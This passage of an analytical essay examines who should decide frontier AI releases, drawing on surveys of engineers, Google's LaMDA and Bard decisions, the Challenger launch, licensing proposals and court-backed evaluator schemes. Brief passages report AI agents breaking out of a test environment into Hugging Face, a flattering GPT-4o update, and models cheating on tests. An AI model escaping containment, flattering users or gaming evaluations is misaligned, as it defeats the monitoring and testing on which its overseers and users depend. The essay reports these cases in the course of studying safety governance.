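He estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Each of these figures is the middle of a wide range of possible outcomes and depends on his assumptions about how AI progress works. The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

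Even if Lifland is right, the training delay may have been worthwhile. A few weeks of security work could prevent theft of the weights, whether or not the delay postpones more dangerous AI. Lifland also sees value in practising the 14-day wait. But neither measure gives safety researchers much more time to learn how to control far more capable models, which some of the dissenters wanted.

This stems from a disagreement about how much time is needed to reduce the risks. Amodei believes that with the right choices, developers can make them "very small". He thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the technology could bring great benefits, including treatments for disease. Lifland thinks very low risk would require many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants American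 companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China they are serious, and he wants a negotiated international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the companies resume research as slowly as they could without losing the lead.

### Who would gain control?

Some critics think Amodei's proposals go too far. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that Amodei devotes pages to making AI trustworthy but none to ensuring that the officials who could shut it down are trustworthy too. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which quotes him, reports that he also fears large companies will write the rules and keep newcomers out.

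This overlooks some of the limits Amodei wants to put on the regulator. He wants a defined process for blocking a model, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The suspension of Fable 5 in June showed that the government can already intervene abruptly without such a process. But a process doesn't guarantee good judgement, and an agency that could stop training as well as sales would have far more influence over a company. Lifland sees many huge problems with this power, but would still rather give it to the government than trust companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

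Le Pogam's argument about newcomers is stronger. As with approval before release, a start-up trying to reach the frontier would bear the same costs as Anthropic with much less money. OpenAI's plan could have a similar effect without any law, because the companies agreeing on the limits would be those already near them.

Rivals could also gain if Anthropic slows down alone. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei hopes other companies will follow Anthropic's example, and in September OpenAI matched his commitment to embedded evaluators. Matching a delay is more expensive than matching that commitment, and a competitor that expects Anthropic to pause has a commercial reason to keep going.

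## What studies find about engineers acting on their values

The cases of people who resigned, protested or talked to reporters in 2026 reveal little about the much larger number of engineers who had doubts but kept working, or who had no doubts. Researchers have studied engineers more broadly through experiments, interviews and surveys, though mostly outside the companies that build frontier models.

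### An experiment with a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and intends it as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code affects developers' decisions. They asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a fictional company as lead developer. They told about half, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the ACM code was the backbone, and gave them a short version and a link to the full text. Everyone then chose between two actions, or answered "unsure", in each of 11 situations.

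The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. In one situation, modelled on Volkswagen's cheating in emissions tests, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code were willing to write software to evade a test, as were 21 of the 56 who did not see it.

This is weaker evidence against codes than it seems. The control group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general appeal rather than with no message at all. The experiment was also so small that if the code had reduced the share of professionals willing to cheat from 40% to 30%, it would have found a statistically significant difference only about one time in five. Earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results, and several found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code.

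Written scenarios also leave out much of what affects behaviour at work. Participants risked nothing by refusing, so they may have chosen more ethically than they would at work. They couldn't ask a colleague for advice or propose a third option. But a code might help more in a real company, where an engineer can quote it to a manager and the company can discipline people who break it.

The researchers did find one difference among the students. None of the 19 who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that notorious cases may influence developers more than principles do. Another possible explanation is that students who follow such news were already more careful.

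Volkswagen's engineers had raised objections with their managers but did not go to the authorities. They had already recognised the problem, so a code of ethics that helped them recognise it would not have been enough.

### What engineers do about their concerns

In *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on. They received 115 responses from six continents in the summer of 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. The most common concerns were military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

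Objections were harder to resolve when they threatened more of the company's business:

| What the engineer objected to | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | An error in a safety simulation for construction cranes | The company investigated and found a data-entry mistake |
| A feature | Rounding of map coordinates that would wrongly deny some people insurance | The client refused to change it, a manager threatened to fire the engineer, and he quit |
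| A product | Telecoms software that the engineer suspected was used for surveillance | He worked less on it, because it was already in use and he felt powerless |
| The whole business | Payday lending | The engineer thought it was pointless to object |

The case closest to a release decision involved hospital software. An engineer thought a rushed update would endanger patients, and told his manager that he would rather be fired than work on it. The managers then reconsidered whether they needed the update. Another engineer persuaded a team to stop trying to identify people from photographs and instead only check whether two pictures showed the same person. He was worried about surveillance, but argued that the team lacked the staff for the harder task.

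Refusing to take part had less predictable effects. One person turned down a contract, and the company hired someone else. Another resigned and later heard that the client had cancelled the project. Some stayed and deliberately did poor work, which could be dangerous if the task were a safety test.

Engineers' finances often determined what they could do. One respondent, asked what had made it harder to act, wrote only "Money." Another found it easier after inheriting from his father. Some immigrants risked having to leave the country if they lost their jobs. Staff at frontier developers can usually find other work more easily, but they may have much more to lose, as OpenAI's exit terms showed.

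Citing a code of ethics did not always protect people. One interviewee cited their organisation's code while urging senior managers to spend more on checks or slow down. The interviewee recalled a director warning them that their career in the aid sector was "pretty much over".

Widder and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media, programming forums and a developers' meeting, so their figures do not show how common such concerns are. People with a dramatic story may also have been more likely to respond. Only one interviewee worked for a large technology company at the time, and nobody checked the interviewees' accounts with their managers.

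### Staff whose job is to raise concerns

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former members of responsible AI teams at technology and consulting firms. Product teams were generally friendly to them, but senior managers rarely gave even these ethics specialists the authority or resources to delay a launch.

Teams often consulted the ethics staff after training a model and just before deploying it, when a major change would mean missing the deadline. Interviewees had better experiences when they joined a project at the design stage. One interviewee rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product.

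Companies also judged teams by measures such as revenue and monthly users. One former intern had to find evidence that a platform would lose more money by leaving a harm unaddressed than by restricting the feature that caused it. He never saw such evidence. His team also had three bosses in three months, so colleagues' knowledge and working relationships were easily lost.

Raising a concern was therefore personally risky. Delaying a launch could hurt an employee's chances of promotion, and one employee described loudly calling for "more brakes" as risky. Another, given the pseudonym Dave, had started his company's AI ethics work but left because he expected to discover a serious problem just before or after a launch. He saw no protection if he had to become a whistleblower. Interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to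 the work.

A few interviewees worked at companies with a formal process, in which teams had to assess a product's impact at the start and a committee had to approve sensitive uses. Most of them liked it. It gave teams a reason to consult them early and saved individuals from having to decide whether to make a fuss.

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. The study may have missed people who had the most to fear, or people who were content and saw no reason to take part. It also came before AI companies published safety frameworks, and much of it concerned fairness in ordinary products. Frontier developers now have staff and procedures for catastrophic risks, but GPT-4o's testers still faced a launch date that others had set.

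### What AI researchers want, and what the public wants

Surveys reach more people than interviews, and can include those who have never had a dispute with an employer. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey ran in September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2. Of the 3,030 researchers contacted, 524 answered at least part of it.

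Of these respondents, 68% wanted AI safety to be a higher priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016, although the two surveys defined safety differently. Fifty-nine percent agreed that institutions should review the ethical implications of research before publishing it. The question described this review as a serious discussion, which is much weaker than letting someone block publication.

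Only 22% thought researchers must always share a trained model, while 84% thought they must always share a general description of their methods. The researchers who criticized OpenAI for withholding GPT-2 may therefore have been less typical of the field than they seemed.

Asked what they would do if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31% of respondents said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. These are predictions about an extreme case, and most people find it easier to imagine resigning than to do it. Respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, so they were less likely to have a stake in a product launch.

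Later surveys found that many researchers took extreme risks seriously. In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, according to Fortune (2026). The figure was 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. Schuett and colleagues found strong support for testing before release among the specialists they surveyed in 2023. But a researcher who sees a 5% risk may still oppose delay because they value the benefits or think a less careful developer would take the lead.

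Zhang and colleagues compared researchers' answers with those from a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. Both groups placed data privacy, mass surveillance and the safety of self-driving cars among the five most important problems. Researchers were slightly more concerned than the public about failures of critical AI systems, but less concerned about making AI safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values.

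Researchers and the public disagreed more about whom to trust. On a scale from 0 to 3, average trust in the United Nations was 1.74 among researchers and 1.06 among the public. Average trust in the US military was 0.73 among researchers working in the United States and 1.56 among the public. Researchers were also less worried about competition between the United States and China (1.77 against 2.52). Nationality explains only part of this gap, since researchers who took their first degree in the United States averaged 1.90.

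Selling and Strimling (2026) conclude from newer data and existing studies in *Shaping AI from within* that AI developers' values and ideology still differ significantly from the public's. Engineers who act on their conscience may be right, but they can't assume they are doing what most people would want.

### Newer surveys of developers

Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), in *A New Digital Divide?*, surveyed 421 software developers in Silicon Valley and the wider Bay Area in mid-2024. Of these, 78% thought technology could unintentionally undermine democratic ideals, and about 80% had faced ethical dilemmas at work. 81% said the chief executive's or founder's personal values influenced their products "a great deal" or "a fair amount". This fits the release decisions described earlier, in which a few executives usually had the final say.

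IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that more than half of developers had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, yet 74% would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms, such as a security feature for watching citizens. This suggests that many developers who worry about the effects of technology would still build a controversial feature. Some of the 74% may have had a defensible use in mind, such as catching criminals, so they wouldn't necessarily be doing something they believed was wrong.

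The survey covered software developers in general, so its results may not apply to people who build frontier models. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer, 2025) surveyed a group closer to them, 414 people in AI roles in 43 countries, and found that their familiarity with AI ethics varied.

AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to answer an anonymous survey about how their companies manage risk, and promised to publish a report. Anonymity should make people more candid, but those with a grievance may be more likely to take part.

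### From values to decisions

The surveys suggest that many engineers and researchers hold cautious values, at least when they give up nothing by being cautious. Most want more attention to safety and some review before publication. It is much less certain that most would delay a particular model, because respondents seldom had to weigh a specific danger against a useful product, a rival's launch or their own shares.

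Many engineers also voice concerns, usually inside the company first. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, most of those who opposed each kind of military work said they would tell a superior, while far fewer said they would go to the media. Fear still affects how openly people speak. Fortune reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed the July 2026 letter on slowing automated AI development. Nearly a quarter of the signatories listed by 28 July were anonymous, according to akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list. None of these studies can show what share of worried engineers stay silent, because silent people are also hard to recruit for interviews.

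The evidence that speaking up changes decisions is weaker still. Speaking up sometimes works, as in the hospital case. In 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a military project that used AI to analyse images, and Google decided not to renew the contract, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the protest. However, Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms had made at least one recommendation that nobody carried out. This doesn't show that clients ignored most of their advice.

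The successful cases suggest that an objection is more likely to succeed if it comes early, fits the company's own goals, or comes from people the company can't easily replace. But interviews tend to miss quiet successes, such as when a manager drops a plan because staff would object. Developers could provide better evidence by recording every safety objection made before a release and publishing how many led to a new test, a stronger safeguard or a delay. An outside reviewer would also have to judge which objections were right, since a company that rejects 90 out of 100 may be ignoring its engineers or correctly dismissing false alarms.

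## Individual values or institutional rules: the arguments

Engineers sometimes persuade a company to change its plans, but both the engineers who object and the managers who overrule them can be wrong. Google's early chatbots are a useful test for any view about who should decide, because employees' values did not always favor caution. In 2021 some employees wanted to release a chatbot that executives held back, and in 2023 executives released one even though other employees wanted to hold it back.

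### Google's LaMDA and Bard

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google, started building a chatbot as a side project. Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer design that most language models use, later joined him, and the team renamed it LaMDA. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report, describes how the two pushed Google to give outside researchers access to LaMDA, build the technology into its voice assistant and offer a public demonstration. Executives refused several times, at least once because the program did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asked both men to stay but would not promise a release. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, which released its own chatbots the following year.

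Google's spokesman replied that a research prototype is far from a reliable product that people can safely use every day. De Freitas and Shazeer declined interviews, so the story relies mostly on people who heard them speak or knew of the events. Executives may have had other reasons to refuse. Current and former employees said the company's leaders worried about its reputation and its search advertising business, so it is hard to tell whether the safety standards alone would have stopped the release.

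In December 2022, soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google's leaders declared a "code red". Google scores its products on their readiness for release, and Jen Gennai, who led its AI governance, told colleagues that they still needed 100% in areas such as child safety. On fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, she thought 80% or 85% might be enough. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reprints a Bloomberg investigation that drew on internal documents and 18 current and former workers. One employee who tested the new chatbot, Bard, called it "a pathological liar". Another found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. In February 2023, an employee posted a message, seen by nearly 7,000 colleagues, asking Google not to launch Bard.

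In March, according to people familiar with the matter, Gennai overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her team concluded that Bard was not ready. Google opened Bard to the public soon after and called it an experiment.

Gennai said the decision wasn't solely hers. By her account, she added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. In her quoted statement, she doesn't say whether those leaders also saw her team's conclusion that Bard was not ready. That matters because leaders can accept a list of risks much more easily than a recommendation not to launch. Some employees also thought that Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its rivals. The investigation included no report that anyone had come to harm by following Bard's advice.

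The two accounts together suggest that encouraging engineers to act on their values would not always make companies more cautious. De Freitas and Shazeer believed chatbots would transform how people search for information. Some of their colleagues thought the public should get new technology as soon as possible, because feedback would improve it faster. These are reasonable views about what is good for people, even if ambition also played a part.

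A third engineer, Blake Lemoine, concluded that Google's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He said Google had considered releasing a version of it in May 2022 but decided not to after his conclusion began to cause controversy inside the company. Google fired him after he published his conversations with LaMDA, and said his concerns lacked merit. If he is right about the cause, he delayed a product for a reason Google considered baseless.

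### The case for individual judgement

People who build and test a system notice faults that no rule covers. Employees who tried Bard found that it gave dangerous advice, and nobody could have written a rule for every question that users might ask it. Some OpenAI testers felt that the April 2025 version of GPT-4o was slightly off, although the company had no launch test for flattery.

However, a tester who sees a dangerous answer doesn't know how often ordinary users would get it, or whether other chatbots are worse. People can also grow fond of what they build. De Freitas and Shazeer knew LaMDA better than the executives who blocked its release, and they wanted it made public. A company therefore has good reason to investigate whatever its engineers notice, but less reason to let them make the final decision.

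Engineers who use their own judgement can also notice when people follow the wording of a rule but defeat its purpose. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive Bard's faults as long as the company called it an experiment. An engineer who cares why the rule exists will ask whether calling Bard an experiment makes its advice on scuba diving any safer.

But personal judgement can bend in the same way, and outsiders are less likely to notice. An engineer with company shares and a looming deadline may sincerely decide that a problem is minor, and there is no written standard to compare that decision with. Outsiders can see that Google relaxed its view of fairness because Gennai expressed it as a number. Rules do need people who care about their purpose, but that is a reason to have both rules and engineers with good values.

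The moral argument for individual judgement is that an engineer who knowingly helps to release a dangerous model is responsible for doing so, even if a manager approved it. This justifies a right to refuse the work, but it doesn't follow that the engineer should decide whether anybody else may do it. A member of parliament who votes against a law and loses usually does nothing wrong by accepting the result, and an engineer who loses a fair and careful internal review may be in a similar position.

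Finally, companies need people with rare skills, and those people can refuse work even where no law protects them. Few employees have more bargaining power than Shazeer had, but even his was limited. Pichai personally appealed to the two men to stay, yet still didn't give them the release they wanted.

A cautious worker who leaves may also make the company less cautious. Suppose a company delays any release that at least six of its ten testers oppose, and six usually oppose risky models. Then three of them resign. If only one of the three people willing to replace them would oppose a risky model, the next such model will draw four objections and the company will release it. People who leave can also take their skills to a company with fewer restraints. Because Google refused to release LaMDA, some of its engineers left and founded a start-up that released chatbots within about a year.

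Defenders of refusal can answer that people with rare skills take time to replace, and that a credible threat to resign may be enough. This holds when several important people object to the same release. A single tester whose colleague can take over the next day has much less power, so the argument supports refusing together more than resigning alone.

### The case for rules

If a company agrees on a rule months before a launch, employees can point to it instead of having to win an argument the night before. Managers can also point to it when a customer or investor complains about the delay. But a company can relax its own rules under the same commercial pressure, as Google did after ChatGPT appeared and Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. Rules are most likely to hold under that pressure when the company can't change them alone.

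Rules can also make decisions more consistent. Two models with the same test results should need the same safeguards, whoever makes the decision. Google seems to have been inconsistent, since it cited its principles to block LaMDA and then released Bard, which used part of the same technology.

Google's decisions to hold back De Freitas and Shazeer's chatbot and later release Bard may have been more consistent than they look. De Freitas and Shazeer tried to add their chatbot to Google's voice assistant when more than 500 million people a month were using it, while Google launched Bard as a limited experiment with disclaimers. A rigid rule might have treated both releases the same way. However, Google had also refused the team's earlier request for a limited release, so the difference in scale explains only part of its change in position.

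Outsiders can inspect a written rule and check whether a company followed it, which they can't do with an engineer's conscience. The usual complaint is that written rules lead companies to concentrate on documents. In *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, Albergotti (2025) quotes an analyst for the technology group Chamber of Progress as saying that SB 53, California's AI safety bill, "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". OpenAI compared the bill to a Californian environmental law from 1970 that, in Albergotti's view, began as a simple requirement and led to long legal battles over building anything.

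This is a fair warning about how rules can grow. But a law that punished only harm would come too late to prevent a catastrophe, and outsiders can't check anything beforehand unless somebody keeps records. A short report listing which tests failed is more useful than a long one with assurances that the company takes safety seriously.

The democratic argument is that a few unelected engineers should not decide what risks everyone else must take. Surveys have found that engineers' values differ from the public's. Voters can't remove these engineers, but they have at least some influence over laws.

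Yet companies wrote most of the rules that govern releases today, so those rules mainly transfer power from engineers to executives, who are also unelected. New laws may leave much of the decision to experts as well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's proposals for regulation give much more detail on how federal law would override state laws than on how to measure danger, where to set thresholds and what kind of institution would assess models. The people who settle those last three questions will make many of the important choices.

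People who object to unelected engineers making these decisions because they value democratic control should worry more about unilateral releases than about unilateral refusals. If an engineer refuses to work on a model, the company can assign someone else, but an engineer who leaks the weights, or a company that publishes them, decides for everybody, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

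### The problem of many hands

Both sides assume that somebody is responsible for a release, but in a large organisation it can be hard to say who. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. Many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, which makes it difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible.

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o fits this pattern. Engineers made several changes that each looked harmless, testers reported only a vague unease, and the people who approved the launch saw good scores. Everyone could say that their own contribution was small and that nobody had intended the result.

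Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects blaming only individuals, because this may punish people who could not have prevented the harm, or let a leader "take responsibility" without suffering consequences. Thompson also rejects blaming only the organisation, because this treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent. Thompson thinks individuals are responsible to the extent that their acts or omissions helped to cause the harm and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

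Thompson then examines common excuses, such as "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If that excuse worked for one person, it would work for every possible replacement, and nobody would be responsible. Suppose a release needs two of three executives' signatures and all three sign. Each can truthfully say that the model would have been released anyway. Thompson responds by asking whether a person's act would have been necessary if the others' acts had not already been enough. If only one of the other two had signed, each executive's signature would have been necessary, so each executive is a cause of the release.

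Ignorance doesn't excuse executives if it is negligent. To be at fault, they don't need to have foreseen the exact mistake, only that such mistakes were likely, for example because staff had strong reasons to finish quickly. When executives say they had no choice, they usually mean that they disliked all their options. A company facing a rival's launch can still wait, even though it may lose customers.

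Blaming individuals has limits even when done carefully, because the harm may be far greater than anything they did wrong, and organisations often avoid naming anyone after a disaster. The commission that investigated the 11 September 2001 attacks chose not to assign individual blame, and one of its co-chairs later said a list of culprits would have "blown the commission apart".

Thompson therefore wants organisations to make specific people responsible, in advance, for finding flaws in how the organisation works and getting them corrected. If these overseers neglect this duty, others will know whom to hold responsible. Overseers should be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because people often learn most about an organisation by working closely with its staff. In the GPT-4o case, an overseer could have been responsible for testing how separate changes to the model worked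 together. But that person could become a scapegoat if the company did not also give them the power to delay a launch.

### What a professional duty adds to conscience

In January 1986, an engineer named Robert Lund had the power to prevent a space shuttle launch. He was vice-president for engineering at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets. The evening before Challenger was due to take off, his engineers unanimously recommended against launching. The temperature would be close to freezing, and they feared that the O-rings sealing the joints between the rockets' sections would fail in the cold. They had done almost no tests below 40°F (4°C), so they could not prove it.

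NASA would not launch without Thiokol's approval, but NASA managers were appalled by how thin the evidence was and urged the company to reconsider. Thiokol also had commercial reasons to agree. According to the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2013), the contract had earned Thiokol $150 million in profits, and a NASA manager had said he wanted to discuss moving some of the company's work to a competitor.

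Lund's boss, Jerald Mason, then told him, "Take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat," according to an account by the philosopher Michael Davis reprinted in *Ethics & Professional Responsibility*. Lund changed his mind and approved the launch. The next morning an O-ring failed and the shuttle exploded, killing all seven people on board.

Luegenbiehl and Davis (1992), in *Engineering Codes of Ethics*, use the case to explain what a professional code adds to private conscience. Without a code, an engineer who thinks a project is too dangerous can object only on personal grounds. The employer can treat the objection as a quirk and find another engineer who doesn't share it. If putting public safety first is part of being an engineer, the next engineer should object too. The code therefore protects engineers who behave well from competition by those who don't.

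This works only if nearly everyone follows the code. Suppose an employer asks five engineers in turn to approve something unsafe, and each decides independently. If each engineer has a 50% chance of refusing, there is a 3% chance that all five refuse. That rises to 59% if each has a 90% chance of refusing, and to 95% if each has a 99% chance. Luegenbiehl and Davis accept that a code nobody follows would give an engineer no professional reason to obey it.

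They also explain why Lund could not make an exception for himself. His reasons were his own job and his company's future, but almost any engineer under pressure could say the same. If those reasons excused Lund, they would excuse everyone, and engineers could no longer rely on one another. Lund was bound by the code even if he had never promised to follow it. In *Ethics and Engineering*, Davis imagines the profession replying, "You committed yourself to the code when you claimed to be an engineer."

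Davis's view may also help to explain why developers who read a code of ethics in McNamara and colleagues' experiment made much the same choices as those who didn't. Davis holds that a code has force because engineers expect one another to follow it and support those who do, and participants who read it alone had no such support.

*Engineering Practice and Engineering Ethics* argues that people are mistaken to blame the Challenger disaster on managers who put the schedule before safety. It cites the sociologist Diane Vaughan, in whose account engineers and managers had gradually come to accept O-ring damage as normal over many earlier flights. If she is right, a braver Lund might have stopped that launch, but engineers as a profession also needed to question standards they had helped to loosen. AI developers' standards could loosen in the same way if each new model cheats slightly more often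 than the last and staff get used to it.

The codes would not have given Lund a clear answer. They required engineers to hold public safety "paramount" but also to serve their employers faithfully. It was unclear whether astronauts counted as part of the public, and no manual contained safety standards for these O-rings. "Paramount" could not mean avoiding all risk to anyone, since that would rule out aeroplanes and chemical plants. A code for AI engineers would have the same difficulty until somebody decided how much risk is acceptable. In his review of Davis's book *Thinking Like an Engineer*, Byrne (2000) thinks it is perhaps inevitable that Davis gets conflicting results, because he judges engineering largely by codes that engineers wrote for themselves.

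### Could AI engineers have licences?

Most American engineers do not need a licence, and their professional societies seldom enforce their codes. Sharma (2023), in *Setting a Higher Bar*, proposes a much stricter system for people who build AI. They would need approved training and a licence, and would be bound by standards written by independent experts. A professional board could fine them or take away their licences. People harmed by careless work could sue for malpractice, and courts would consider whether the engineer had followed the profession's standards, not just whether something had gone wrong.

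Sharma suggests that the most important benefit of a licence may be a sense of integrity, with engineers accepting a duty to do no harm, as doctors do. A licence would also protect engineers from their managers. Just as a hospital can't cut its budget in a way that forces doctors to commit malpractice, an AI company couldn't impose a deadline that left no time for required safety checks. A manager who ordered an engineer to break the standards would expose the company to lawsuits.

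A professional code would also apply to engineers after they changed jobs. Google's AI principles stopped applying to De Freitas and Shazeer when they left the company, but a professional code would have covered their work at their start-up.

Critics reply that AI has no mature standards to enforce. Sharma answers that professions usually begin with crude rules against the worst practices and improve them over time. This answer is convincing for basic duties, such as documenting tests, but it helps less with the hardest release decisions. OpenAI's staff disagreed about whether a week was long enough to test GPT-4o, and a new profession would probably have had no agreed answer.

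Another objection is that executives, not engineers, decide on releases. At OpenAI the chief executive makes the final decision and would not need a licence unless the law covered people who approve models as well as those who build them. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American body, wants professional licensing standards to apply to anyone who designs, develops, deploys or oversees an AI system that directly affects public safety.

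There is also a discouraging precedent for licensing. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, according to NSPE (2018), and in 2013 the profession introduced a national exam for them. FBPE's *NCEES Ending Software Engineering Discipline Exam*, a notice from Florida's engineering board, reports that 81 people had asked to take it in about five years. NCEES, the council that ran the exam, discontinued it after April 2019. This suggests that a voluntary licence would attract few people. It doesn't show that licences can't work for AI, because most programmers could get jobs without one and so had little reason to take the exam.

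A compulsory licence would have its own drawbacks. The board would need expertise in frontier AI, so many of its members would come from the few companies it was supposed to judge. The licence could also shut out newcomers, such as the two master's students who copied GPT-2, depending on how the law defined building AI. Another article on Lawfare, where Sharma published her proposal, discusses licensing the main stages of development instead: acquiring the computing hardware, training the model and deploying it. This would put the duty on the company that controls the project but give individual engineers less protection.

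### Rules that rely on individual judgement

Several proposals combine rules with personal judgement. The most modest are rules that protect dissent, which leave the release decision with the company but make it safer for employees to say what they know.

If the law had banned OpenAI's exit terms, Jacob Hilton and other former employees could have spoken freely before the press exposed the terms in May 2024. A ban probably would not have delayed GPT-4o, since even employees who complained about the rushed tests expected the model to pass. Protecting dissent gets more information to decision-makers, but they can still ignore it.

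A stronger rule would make a named person sign for each important safety decision. In advice to the US standards agency NIST, NSPE called for a licensed engineer or certified specialist with the authority to approve or reject an AI project. Architects already use a similar system, and Legal 500's *Reasonable Control* (2026) describes an architect's seal as a personal statement that a licensed individual had responsible control of the work. By that standard, an AI engineer should not sign after reading only a summary of the tests.

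In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that the company ran without its product safeguards. Requiring one person to confirm in writing that the test environment could contain the agents could have made a difference. That person would have had a strong reason to ask what was monitoring the agents, and asking would have been part of their job, though they might still have missed the weakness.

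Requiring a signature is a safeguard only to the extent that the signer is free to refuse. Before the Challenger launch, NASA needed Thiokol's approval, Thiokol's managers needed Lund's, and he gave it under pressure. TU Delft's *The Challenger Launch Decision* counts 34 people at three locations in that evening's teleconference, so many others knew about the concerns. A rule that requires a named signature should therefore also protect anyone who refuses to sign, and require a record of any attempt to change their mind.

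The most demanding proposals give an independent body a veto, so that it can act even when everyone inside a company is under the same pressure. Safety experts can't prevent a bad decision if nobody has to consult them. *Engineering Ethics* reports that the official inquiry into the Challenger case was surprised to find, after many hours of testimony, that no one had mentioned NASA's own safety staff.

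Anthropic suggested a version of this in a letter to California's governor in October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic pidió a California que los tribunales puedan suspender modelos de IA* (2026) reports that outside evaluators would have access comparable to that of a bank's external auditors. They could report dangers to the state's Attorney General, who could ask a court to suspend a model's release, internal use or further development. Companies would pay into a state-run fund instead of paying their evaluators directly, and the state could assign evaluators by lottery or rotation. The access would make evaluators well informed and the fund would make them more independent, which would partly meet Thompson's two conditions. OpenAI also wrote to the governor supporting independent auditors, but did not propose letting a government block a model.

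The proposed standard for blocking a model is less clear. Infobae quotes the phrase "imminent risk of catastrophic harm" from the letter, while CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* quotes a passage that refers only to "a serious risk". A court could block far more models under the second phrase. A judge would make the final decision, so the evaluators could warn of a risk but could not block a model themselves.

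The difference would have mattered for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. After the release, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about whether its safety framework required extra safeguards for the model. A court that could act only against imminent catastrophe would probably have let the launch proceed. An independent body with a full veto could have decided what the framework meant before the release, and OpenAI would have had to add the safeguards, prove that the model lacked long-range autonomy, or wait. Customers might have waited weeks for a useful programming tool because one sentence in the framework was badly written. OpenAI could have avoided the delay by asking the body about the wording before it finished the model.
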